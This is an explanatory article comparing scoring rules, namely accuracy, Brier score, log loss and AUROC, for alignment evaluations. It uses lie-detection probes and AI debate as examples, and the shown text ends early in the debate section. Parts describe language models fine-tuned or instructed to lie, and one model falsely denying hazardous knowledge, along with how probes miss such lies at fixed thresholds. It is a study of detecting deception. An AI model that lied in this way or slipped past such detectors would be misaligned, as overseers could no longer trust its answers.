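# How the Choice of Scoring Rule Changes Conclusions in Alignment Evaluations

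## What do accuracy, Brier score, log loss and AUROC each measure?

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as the people responsible for it intend, or whether a tool for supervising such a system works. The tool might be a lie detector, a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers as people would, or a debate between two AIs in front of a judge. Researchers usually run the evaluation on examples whose right answers they already know, then summarize the outputs as one number, using a rule called a metric, so that they can compare systems. Because metrics measure different things, the same outputs can look good under one and poor under another.

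### From a raw score to a headline number

In the lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), each row of data is a transcript with a question, a language model's reply, and a label for whether the reply is a lie. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and then gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The label is y = 1 for a lie and y = 0 for an honest reply.

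Suppose a detector reads each transcript and outputs a probability p that the reply is a lie. To get verdicts, the evaluator picks a threshold, say 0.5, and flags every reply with p at or above it. The evaluator then compares the verdicts with the labels, counts how many are right and wrong, and calculates the reported score from those counts. Some metrics use the probabilities directly instead of the verdicts.

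Real lie detectors follow the same steps. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compares four of them. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It scores each token (word or word fragment) of a reply, and the average over the reply is the raw score. The team set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary instructions. Another detector is a second language model that reads the transcript, including the first model's written reasoning, and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the first model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie, a cut-off the team chose by rule of thumb. Neither raw score is a probability, so only some metrics can be applied to them.

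On models that the team had fine-tuned to lie, the probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 and a median AUROC of 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 on both metrics. Both results are correct, but the probe looks close to useless by balanced accuracy and fairly informative by AUROC.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 replies, 100 of which are lies. It flags 70 of the lies and wrongly flags 90 of the honest replies. The confusion table shows the four possible results.

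| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 70 true positives (TP) | 30 false negatives (FN) |
| Honest reply | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

All the threshold-based metrics come out of these four cells.

| Metric | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 100/1,000 = 0.10 |
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 70/100 = 0.70 |
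| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 90/900 = 0.10 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 70/160 = 0.44 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 880/1,000 = 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80 |
| F1 for lies | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 140/260 = 0.54 |
| F1 for honest replies | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 1,620/1,740 = 0.93 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | 0.73 |

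An accuracy of 0.88 is worse than that of a detector that never flags anything, which would be right about all 900 honest replies and score 0.90. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) makes the same point with an example in which 95% of cases belong to one class, so always predicting that class gives 95% accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of honest replies that the detector does not flag), so the detector that never flags anything gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. It also does not change when the mix of cases changes, which is why Cooney and colleagues report it.

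Precision, unlike TPR and FPR, changes with the proportion of lies. If half of the 1,000 replies are lies and the detector's TPR and FPR stay at 0.70 and 0.10, it flags 350 lies and 50 honest replies, so precision doubles from 0.44 to 0.88. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. TPR and FPR are conditional on the truth, which nobody knows at the time of the verdict, while precision is the chance that a flagged case is a real one.

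The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It leaves out true negatives, so its value depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women. At a threshold of 10%, the model produced 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 296 true negatives and 20 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.82. If benign tumours are the positive class instead, the same predictions give an F1 of 0.76. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of both classes, so it doesn't depend on which one is called positive, but it still has no very natural meaning. Van Calster and colleagues review 32 performance measures, and F1 is the only one that fails both of their tests for a good measure.

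Every number in the table except the base rate also depends on the threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. One probe mostly ranked these lies above honest answers, but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which was again set to flag 1% of Alpaca replies. The resulting TPR of zero limits balanced accuracy to at most 0.5, however well the probe ranks the replies.

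Accuracy is still the default. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Across the survey, under 15% used the Brier score and under 5% used log loss.

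### Scoring the probability itself

Accuracy scores only a detector's verdict, so it ignores how confident the detector was. With a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same verdict and get the same credit. The Brier score and log loss compare the probability itself with the true label.

For a single reply, the Brier score is (p − y)². If the detector outputs 0.9 and the reply is a lie, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the reply is honest, it is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct label, so it is −ln p for a lie and −ln(1 − p) for an honest reply. For an output of 0.9, log loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the reply is a lie and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it is honest. Evaluators average either score over the test set, and lower is better.

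The Brier score and log loss differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If the probability given to a wrong answer rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the Brier score goes from 0.81 to 0.98, and its maximum is 1. Log loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, and it is infinite when the probability reaches 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared real forecasts of solar flares, and the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had an infinite mean log loss. A mean log loss becomes infinite if even one outcome occurs that the forecast gave probability zero. The paper cites the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such an error as "an unforgivable sin". Whether he was right depends on how bad it would be to rule out something that then happens, and in safety work it can be very bad.

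A Brier score means little without a benchmark. The natural benchmark is a detector that always outputs the base rate, b. Its expected Brier score is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half of the replies are lies, 0.09 when a tenth are, and 0.0099 when one in a hundred is. A score of 0.05 is therefore much better than the benchmark when half of the replies are lies, but much worse when one in a hundred is.

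Scoring conventions also vary between papers. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better, and sums the Brier score over both possible outcomes. The correct 0.9 prediction above therefore scores −0.02 instead of 0.01. Rankings stay the same, but scores from two papers may not be comparable.

### Proper scoring rules

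A scoring rule scores a stated probability against the actual outcome. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

The Brier score passes the stricter test, and the proof is short. Suppose that the true probability of a lie is q and the detector outputs p. With probability q the reply is a lie and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is

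q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the expected score is lowest only when p = q, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging to 0.5 gives 0.25. Log loss is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest only when p = q.

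With accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 and the same q = 0.7, an output of 0.7 leads to a flag, which is right 70% of the time. An output of 0.51 or 0.99 leads to the same flag, so its expected accuracy is also 70%. Accuracy at this threshold is proper because no output does better in expectation than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because many dishonest outputs do equally well.

*Properization* (2018) disputes blog posts that flatly call accuracy improper, while Van Calster and colleagues call it improper at every threshold except 0.5. These positions are compatible because whether accuracy is proper depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and q is still 0.7, truthfully reporting 0.7 produces no flag, and the verdict "honest" is right only 30% of the time. Reporting 0.9 instead produces a flag that is right 70% of the time, so exaggerating raises expected accuracy.

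An evaluator would presumably set the threshold at 0.8 because a false accusation does more harm than a missed lie. But accuracy penalizes both kinds of error equally, as Flores and colleagues show. Matching the penalties to the threshold fixes this. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a family of proper scores that, at threshold t, penalize a false alarm by 2t and a miss by 2(1 − t). At t = 0.8 with q = 0.7, the average penalty is now 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 for flagging and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for not flagging, so an honest report of 0.7, which falls below the threshold, leads to the better decision. The Brier score is the unweighted average of this penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Log loss also sums the penalty over thresholds, but with much more weight on those near 0 and 1.

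Whether a metric rewards true probabilities matters even for a probe, which has no incentives, because developers use metrics to choose among versions. Cooney and colleagues, for example, searched over model layers and several types of classifier on a validation set. If developers make such choices by a metric that does not reward true probabilities, they have no reason to expect the selected probe to give them.

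### The ROC curve and AUROC

An evaluator can try every threshold instead of settling on one. Suppose the detector gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold above 0.9, it flags nothing, so TPR and FPR are both zero. Lowering the threshold past 0.9 and then 0.7 catches two lies, which raises TPR to 2/3 while FPR stays at zero. Lowering it past 0.6 adds the first false alarm, so FPR rises to 1/3. Lowering it past 0.4 catches the last lie, and TPR reaches 1. Lowering it past 0.3 and 0.2 adds only false alarms, which brings FPR to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR across these thresholds, and the AUROC is the area under it, which here is 8/9, or 0.89.

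The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. In the example, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which again gives 8/9. The exception is the pair in which the lie scores 0.4 and the honest reply 0.6. Byrne (2015) notes in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* that this is a rescaled Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U statistic, in which ties count as half. A value of 1 means that every lie outranks every honest reply, 0.5 means no separation, and values below 0.5 mean that honest replies tend to outrank lies. One of the benchmark probes that Al Zami and colleagues discuss had an AUROC of 0.12 on the lies about hazardous knowledge, so it ranked the honest answer above the lie in about 88% of pairs.

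AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change under any transformation that preserves that order. Squaring the six scores, for example, gives the lies 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16, and the honest replies 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. The same eight pairs are ordered correctly, so AUROC is still 0.89, but the mean Brier score worsens from 0.158 to 0.190 and log loss from 0.479 to 0.556. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 stays at four out of six only because two changes cancel out. The detector no longer flags the honest reply that had 0.6, but it now misses the lie that had 0.7.

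Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of their tumour model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged at 0.91. But a doctor who followed the new probabilities would advise even women at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

This also explains the two results for the probe that Cooney and colleagues tested. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it scores a random lie above a random honest reply about three times in four, so its scores help separate the two. But its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that, at the threshold borrowed from Alpaca, it classifies replies barely better than guessing.

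### Calibration and discrimination

Two separate virtues have been in play. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the replies to which a detector gives 0.3, about 30% should be lies. Discrimination is how well the scores separate lies from honest replies, whatever their absolute size. (When lie-detection researchers write of "calibrating" a threshold to a 1% flag rate they mean something else, namely choosing the cut-off.)

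A detector can have calibration or discrimination without the other. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies with 100 lies, a detector that outputs 0.10 for every reply is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the replies are lies. But it has no discrimination, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Suppose a second detector outputs 0.02 for each lie and 0.01 for each honest reply. It discriminates perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it is poorly calibrated because all the replies it gives a 2% chance of being lies are lies. Its Brier score is 0.096, slightly worse than the first detector's 0.090.

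Anyone with labelled data can easily repair such a detector by mapping 0.02 to 1 and 0.01 to 0. No such mapping can help the detector that outputs 0.10 every time. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about their tumour model, which separated the cases well but underestimated the risk, with 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Recalibration brought the probabilities closer to the truth but could not improve discrimination, because it kept the cases in the same order.

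The Brier score is sensitive to both virtues at once, and Dimitriadis and colleagues show how to take it apart. They first recalibrate the forecasts, replacing each one with an observed frequency while never reversing their order. The improvement in the mean score is the miscalibration term. The amount by which the recalibrated forecasts then beat a constant forecast at the base rate is the discrimination term. The score of that constant forecast is the uncertainty term, which depends only on the test set. Then

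mean Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

In the solar-flare comparison, where uncertainty was 0.211, the Korean forecast had miscalibration of only 0.007 but discrimination of only 0.035. A forecast from Trinity College Dublin had higher miscalibration, at 0.034, and higher discrimination, at 0.052. Their Brier scores were close, at 0.184 and 0.193, because the Dublin forecast's better discrimination partly offset its worse calibration, a difference that can't be seen from the Brier scores alone.

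### Is AUROC a scoring rule?

AUROC is not strictly a scoring rule. A scoring rule takes one probability and one outcome, but AUROC cannot score a single reply because it needs at least one lie and one honest reply to compare. It also works with scores that aren't probabilities, such as a language-model judge's grades from 0 to 10, which is a large part of its appeal for comparing detectors whose outputs are otherwise not comparable. However, as Byrne points out, it does not measure calibration.

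Byrne also shows that, in contrived cases, AUROC can reward a ranking that misrepresents the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose there are four replies and three possibilities: the first two are the only lies (probability 1/2), the third is the only lie (7/16), or the fourth is the only lie (1/16). An honest ranking puts the first two replies on top, because each has a 1/2 probability of being a lie, and its expected AUROC is 31/48. Moving the third reply to the top raises this to 33/48. When the third reply is the only lie, every pair in the calculation includes it, so ranking it correctly adds more to the score. This problem disappears if the forecaster knows the number of lies in advance or if the outcomes are independent, and it is probably not a serious concern for most lie-detection test sets.

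People informally use "scoring rule" for any of these metrics, including AUROC and balanced accuracy, and for schemes that score systems that may decline to answer. This causes problems only when someone assumes that every "scoring rule" must reward reporting true probabilities, since only the Brier score and log loss always do so among the metrics here.

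## Why can two sound metrics rank the same systems in opposite order?

The Brier score and log loss can rank different judges first on the same outputs, even though both reward a judge for stating its true probabilities.

Suppose three judges each answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply is a lie. The table lists the probability each judge gave to the right answer.

| Judge | Probability given to the right answer | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
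|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 nine times, 0.001 once | 90% | 0.0998 | 0.692 |
| B | 0.7 eight times, 0.4 twice | 80% | 0.1440 | 0.469 |
| C | 0.8 eight times, 0.45 twice | 80% | 0.0925 | 0.338 |

Judge A's nine right answers add almost nothing to either of its scores. Its one mistake adds 0.999² = 0.998 to the Brier total and −ln 0.001 = 6.908 to the log loss total. Dividing the totals by ten gives a Brier score of 0.0998 and a log loss of 0.692. Judge B makes no extreme errors, but every question adds a little to its Brier score, which is (8 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.36)/10 = 0.144.

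Accuracy ranks A first, with B and C tied behind it. The Brier score orders them C, A, B, and log loss orders them C, B, A. Both of these scoring rules are strictly proper, so we can't use propriety to choose between their orderings of A and B. To explain the disagreement, we have to consider how someone would use the probabilities.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose someone has to decide whether to send each reply to a human investigator. An investigation costs C whether or not the reply is a lie, and a lie that nobody investigates does damage L. Flores and colleagues take this model from a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings, where C was the cost of taking precautions and L the damage from an unexpected storm.

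Only the cost ratio c = C/L matters for the decision, so we can set L to 1. Investigating an honest reply then wastes c. Missing a lie costs 1, but catching it would have cost c anyway, so the avoidable cost is 1 − c. Correct decisions have no avoidable cost. Regret is the average avoidable cost per reply.

If a reply has probability p of being a lie, investigating it has an expected regret of (1 − p)c, and ignoring it has an expected regret of p(1 − c). Investigating is better when p is greater than c, so a user who takes the judge's probabilities at face value uses c as the threshold. With c = 0.01, a missed lie is 99 times as bad as a wasted investigation, so a slight suspicion is enough to justify investigating. With c = 0.9, a wasted investigation is nine times as bad as a missed lie, perhaps because it means shutting down a service, and the user needs to be nearly certain that the reply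 is a lie before investigating.

To calculate regret for the three judges, we also need to know which replies were lies. Suppose five of them were. Judge A's mistake was a lie to which it gave a probability of 0.001, while B and C each got one lie and one honest reply wrong. (A different arrangement would change the regrets below, but not the Brier scores or the log losses.)

| Cost ratio c | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
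|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

At a cost ratio of 0.01, a user of B or C investigates all ten replies, five of them unnecessarily, for a regret of 5 × 0.01/10 = 0.005. A user of A investigates four replies and misses one lie, for a regret of 0.99/10 = 0.099, about twenty times as much. At a cost ratio of 0.5, the ranking reverses and A is the best of the three, because it makes one mistake while B and C each make two.

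### Metrics as averages of regret

Accuracy measures regret at a single cost ratio. When c is 1/2, each mistake of either kind costs 1/2, so regret is half the error rate and

accuracy = 1 − 2R(1/2),

where R(c) is the regret at cost ratio c and the threshold is also 1/2. For judge A this gives 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90.

Balanced accuracy also corresponds to a single cost ratio, though less obviously. Averaging the error rates of the two classes amounts to setting c equal to the base rate. If a tenth of replies are lies, a missed lie counts nine times as much as a false alarm, and if one in a hundred is a lie, it counts 99 times as much. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) considers equal costs and costs inversely proportional to class size, and thinks both conventions are almost certainly inappropriate. Researchers adopt them for convenience, not because they have considered how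 bad each error is.

The Brier score covers every cost ratio. Take one lie to which a judge gave probability p. Users with a cost ratio above p miss it, and each has a regret of 1 − c. Adding these up with equal weight on every cost ratio gives

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

For an honest reply, users with a cost ratio below p investigate needlessly, which gives

∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2.

These are the two cases of the Brier score, divided by 2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret when all cost ratios from 0 to 1 are equally likely. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 when they state this theorem, but it appears in their proof. It has no effect on rankings.)

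Log loss comes from the same calculation with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) on each cost ratio. For a lie,

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p,

and for an honest reply the result is −ln(1 − p). The weight is 4 at a cost ratio of 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001. Odds make the pattern easier to see. Log loss gives the same total weight to users for whom a missed lie is 1 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm, to those for whom it is 10 to 100 times as bad, to those for whom it is 100 to 1,000 times as bad, and so on without end. The Brier score gives only about 1% of its weight to all the users for whom a missed lie is more than 100 times as bad.

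Log loss and the Brier score rank A and B in opposite order because log loss gives more weight to users for whom missing a lie is very harmful. Cost ratios below 0.1, which represent these users, contribute 0.461 of A's log loss of 0.692 but only 0.053 of B's. Without those cost ratios, A would be well ahead, with 0.231 against 0.416. In the Brier score, they contribute just 0.019 of A's 0.0998, too little to put A behind B.

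Flores and colleagues trace the idea to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who first wrote proper scoring rules as integrals of this sort in 1966. In 1971 Savage interpreted the variable of integration as a rate of substitution, or how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Schervish showed in 1989 that the integral runs over yes-or-no decisions with different cost ratios. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) also accounted for how users set their thresholds, which becomes important for AUROC.

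Evaluators do not have to average over the whole range of cost ratios. Flores and colleagues also define a Brier score that averages over only the cost ratios users find plausible.

### When every proper scoring rule must agree

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules besides these. For yes-or-no outcomes they all have the same form, which Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, take from Schervish and later work. Each one is a weighted total of regret,

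∫₀¹ w(c) R(c) dc,

where the weight w(c) is never negative. The rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive somewhere in every interval, however short.

A reversal is impossible when one system's regret is no higher than another's at every cost ratio. No choice of weights can then make its total regret higher, so no proper scoring rule can rank it behind. Judge C, for example, gave the right answer a higher probability than judge B did on all ten questions, and its regret is never above B's. Their regret is equal at many cost ratios, including 0.5, which is why their accuracy is the same. But C's regret is lower over whole intervals, such as from 0.2 to 0.3, so every strictly proper scoring rule ranks C ahead.

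If the regret curves cross, however, the ranking can depend on the scoring rule. Each system has lower regret over some range of cost ratios, and a strictly proper rule that concentrates its weight on that range, with a little weight everywhere else, ranks that system higher. The curves for judges A and C cross in this way. C has lower regret at cost ratios between 0.001 and 1/6 and between 0.2 and 0.45, while A has lower regret around 0.5 and above 0.8. C wins under both the Brier score and log loss, but it would lose under a strictly proper rule with most of its weight near 0.5 or 0.9.

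Crossings are probably common. Hand argues that developers tend to improve a classifier in small steps, so most comparisons are between similar systems, and one of two similar systems is seldom better everywhere. He cites a 1998 study in which Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi compared several classifiers on ten standard datasets. Only one dataset had a classifier that was best throughout. The study used ROC curves, but these are closely related to regret curves. If two systems are calibrated and one's ROC curve is never below the other's, its regret is never higher. The classifiers of 1998 are long out of date, so I wouldn't apply the one-in-ten figure to lie detectors, but Hand's reason still applies to comparisons between many versions of the same probe.

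This guarantee does not extend to AUROC. Suppose two detectors score 20 lies and 20 honest replies. A moderate detector gives 0.9 to 18 of the lies and 2 of the honest replies, and 0.1 to everything else. An alarmist detector gives 0.9 to all 20 lies and 3 of the honest replies, and 0.7 to the other 17 honest replies. The alarmist detector has the higher AUROC, 0.925 against 0.90, but its regret is never lower at any cost ratio, and its Brier score is worse, 0.274 against 0.09. Users who take its 0.7 scores at face value investigate many honest replies.

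### Calibration and discrimination in the same example

The alarmist detector discriminated better than the moderate one and was worse only in calibration. Replacing its scores of 0.7 and 0.9 with the observed shares of lies, 0 and 20/23, lowers its Brier score to 0.065, which is better than the moderate detector's 0.09.

The split that Dimitriadis and colleagues apply to the Brier score works for log loss too. For the three judges, it gives the following.

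| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score: miscalibration | 0.016 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Brier score: discrimination | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Log loss: miscalibration | 0.421 | 0.330 | 0.200 |
| Log loss: discrimination | 0.423 | 0.555 | 0.555 |

B and C have the same discrimination because they put the ten replies in the same order. C scores better than B only because it is better calibrated. B is underconfident, because it gives 0.7 to lies in a range where every reply is a lie. A has the worst discrimination under both rules because it gives one lie the same 0.001 as the five honest replies.

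A's calibration is the odd part of the table. It is the best of the three by the Brier score and the worst by log loss. One in six of the replies to which A gave 0.001 was a lie. The squared gap between 0.001 and 1/6 is small, but in terms of odds the error is enormous, about 1 to 999 where it should be 1 to 5. So "which judge is better calibrated?" has no answer either until someone chooses a scoring rule. (With only ten questions, recalibration also fits a good deal of noise.)

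Flores and colleagues found a milder reversal in real data on breast cancer risk. They compared two logistic regression models with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The logistic models had AUROCs of 0.601 and 0.606, against 0.574 for XGBoost, but XGBoost had a slightly better log loss, 0.155 against 0.156. When they split the score into calibration and discrimination, XGBoost was much better calibrated and only slightly worse at discrimination. Its lead in log loss was only 0.001, and all three models had the same Brier score to four decimal places, so the case is better evidence for how a reversal arises than for choosing XGBoost.

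### Hand's objection to AUROC

AUROC ranks the three judges in the opposite order from accuracy. There are 25 pairs of a lie and an honest reply. B and C each put one pair in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 0.96. A ties on five pairs and has the lowest AUROC, 0.90.

Hand's objection is that AUROC weights the cost ratios differently for each system. He assumes that scores are calibrated and that users choose the best threshold for their costs. Under those assumptions, with b as the base rate,

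AUROC = 1 − (average of R(s) over the system's own scores s) / (2b(1 − b)).

In other words, this is the average regret over all replies, with each reply's score used as the cost ratio. A detector with most of its scores near 0.1 is then judged mostly on how well it serves users with a cost ratio near 0.1, while one whose scores cluster around 0.5 is judged mostly at ratios near 0.5. But how bad a missed lie is, compared with a false alarm, is a fact about the problem and can't depend on the detector. Hand compares judging detectors this way to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then declaring the one with the larger number taller.

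Hand's alternative, the H measure, fixes the weights in advance, using a bell-like curve over cost ratios that peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at the extremes. On a small dataset about bank customers, Hand fitted one model to personal details such as age and number of children, and another to financial details such as mortgage payments. The financial model had the higher AUROC, 0.591 against 0.567, but the lower H, 0.035 against 0.038. Both models are close to useless and Hand gives no margins of error, so the example shows only that such reversals can happen. He concedes that his choice of curve is arbitrary, but argues that everyone would at least be using the same one.

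Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the trouble comes from Hand's assumption about users. Real users often don't know the best threshold, and the best one on a validation set may not be the best one later. Suppose instead that a user takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, whatever the costs. If all cost ratios are equally likely and the two classes are equally common, the expected loss is

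1/4 + (1 − AUROC)/2,

on a scale where it is comparable to an error rate. The weights on cost ratios are now the same for every system, so the incoherence disappears. The price is a rather strange user. Even a detector with perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because a threshold chosen at random is often a bad one.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a more sensible user for whom AUROC is also the right summary. This user flags a larger share of cases when missing a case is worse, and uses the scores only to rank the cases. In their example, they compare a naive Bayes model (a simple probabilistic classifier that often gives overconfident scores) with a decision tree on the same data. Naive Bayes has the better AUROC, 0.79 to 0.67, but the tree has the better Brier score, 0.24 to 0.33. Each model's expected loss, averaged over equally likely cost ratios, depends on how the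 user sets the threshold.

| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share flagged matches the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The tree is better if users treat the scores as probabilities, and naive Bayes is better if they use only the order. Naive Bayes has the lowest loss in the table, so someone who chose by Brier score alone would discard the model that can do best, while someone who chose by AUROC alone would pick a model that does badly when its scores are treated as probabilities.

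Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, accept part of this. They show that the original objection doesn't depend on costs, because the same problem appears if one averages the share of correct verdicts over possible thresholds. But they agree that AUROC is coherent when a fixed share of cases must be flagged, as when a fraud team can investigate only a limited number of transactions. One system may then rightly flag a case with a score of 0.91 while another leaves it unflagged, depending on how the other cases scored. They still object that AUROC treats every share as equally likely, from flagging nobody to flagging everybody, which they think is seldom if ever realistic. That seems right for AI oversight too, since a team that can read only 1% of transcripts gains nothing from good ranking in the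 bottom half.

The mathematics on both sides is sound. What remains in dispute is how people use scores, and nobody can settle that from the scores.

### How much does the choice matter among proper scoring rules?

For decades, researchers who compared scoring rules usually found that the choice had little effect on rankings. Merkle and Steyvers quote Staël von Holstein, who wrote in 1970 that different scoring rules lead to "essentially the same rankings", and they cite similar statements by Winkler in 1971 and O'Hagan and colleagues in 2006. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found that rankings under the three rules correlated highly, but that individual forecasters could move many places, especially on questions with more than two possible outcomes.

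Merkle and Steyvers suspected that the reassuring result came from testing only a few popular rules. They used a family of rules with the weight

w(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1),

where α and β are numbers that the evaluator chooses. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives log loss. As both grow together, the weight gathers around 0.5 and the rule approaches accuracy. Unequal values favor one end of the range: the weight centers roughly on a cost ratio of α/(α + β).

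Their data came from a website where members of the public forecast world events, such as changes of leader and new conflicts. Ten forecasters had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between their Brier ranks and their log loss ranks was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One forecaster came third by the Brier score but last by log loss because, much like judge A, they had made some extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Four others moved four places. Under a rule with α = 9 and β = 3, the forecaster who had come sixth by the Brier score came first.

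Ten people is a very small sample, as Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge. Their second test compared each of 624 forecasters with the crowd's average forecast. By the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%, a standard "wisdom of crowds" result. Under a strictly proper rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, or 53%, so the effect nearly disappeared. That rule puts most of its weight on low cost ratios, so it heavily penalizes giving a low probability to an event that then happens. The crowd average was good at predicting that nothing would change but poor at predicting upheavals, which individuals forecast more often.

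This rule gives almost the same score to every forecast from about 0.7 to 1, so in practice it barely rewards precision in that range, and Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend it. But a rule that emphasizes missed rare events is not unusual in safety work, where the rare event may be the whole reason for the evaluation.

They also found that when α and β were equal, as they are for both the Brier score and log loss, the crowd beat just over 80% of individuals whatever the shared value was. Once they fixed the central cost ratio between 0.2 and 0.8, the other details of the rule made little difference. They therefore advise settling the relative cost of the two errors first. But this does not guarantee similar rankings, since the Brier score and log loss both treat the two kinds of error symmetrically and still ranked the ten forecasters very differently.

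Extreme probabilities explain much of the remaining difference. If every forecaster stays between 0.1 and 0.9, their forecasts all lead to the same decisions at cost ratios outside that range, so their regrets there are identical. Only the weights inside the range can affect the ranking, where log loss's weight varies only from 4 to about 11. If judge A had given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.999 and 0.001, it would have ranked first by accuracy, Brier score (0.090) and log loss (0.325). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. A single wrong forecast of 0.999 would therefore hurt a forecaster's score far more on Metaculus.

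## Does the verdict on debate depend on how the judge is scored?

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for supervising AIs that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser. In standard consultancy, the experimenters tell the adviser which answer to defend, and it is the wrong one half of the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses. Most of these studies report the judge's accuracy.

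### Human judges who became more confident but not more accurate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were skeptics. Each judge called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o, and answered again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

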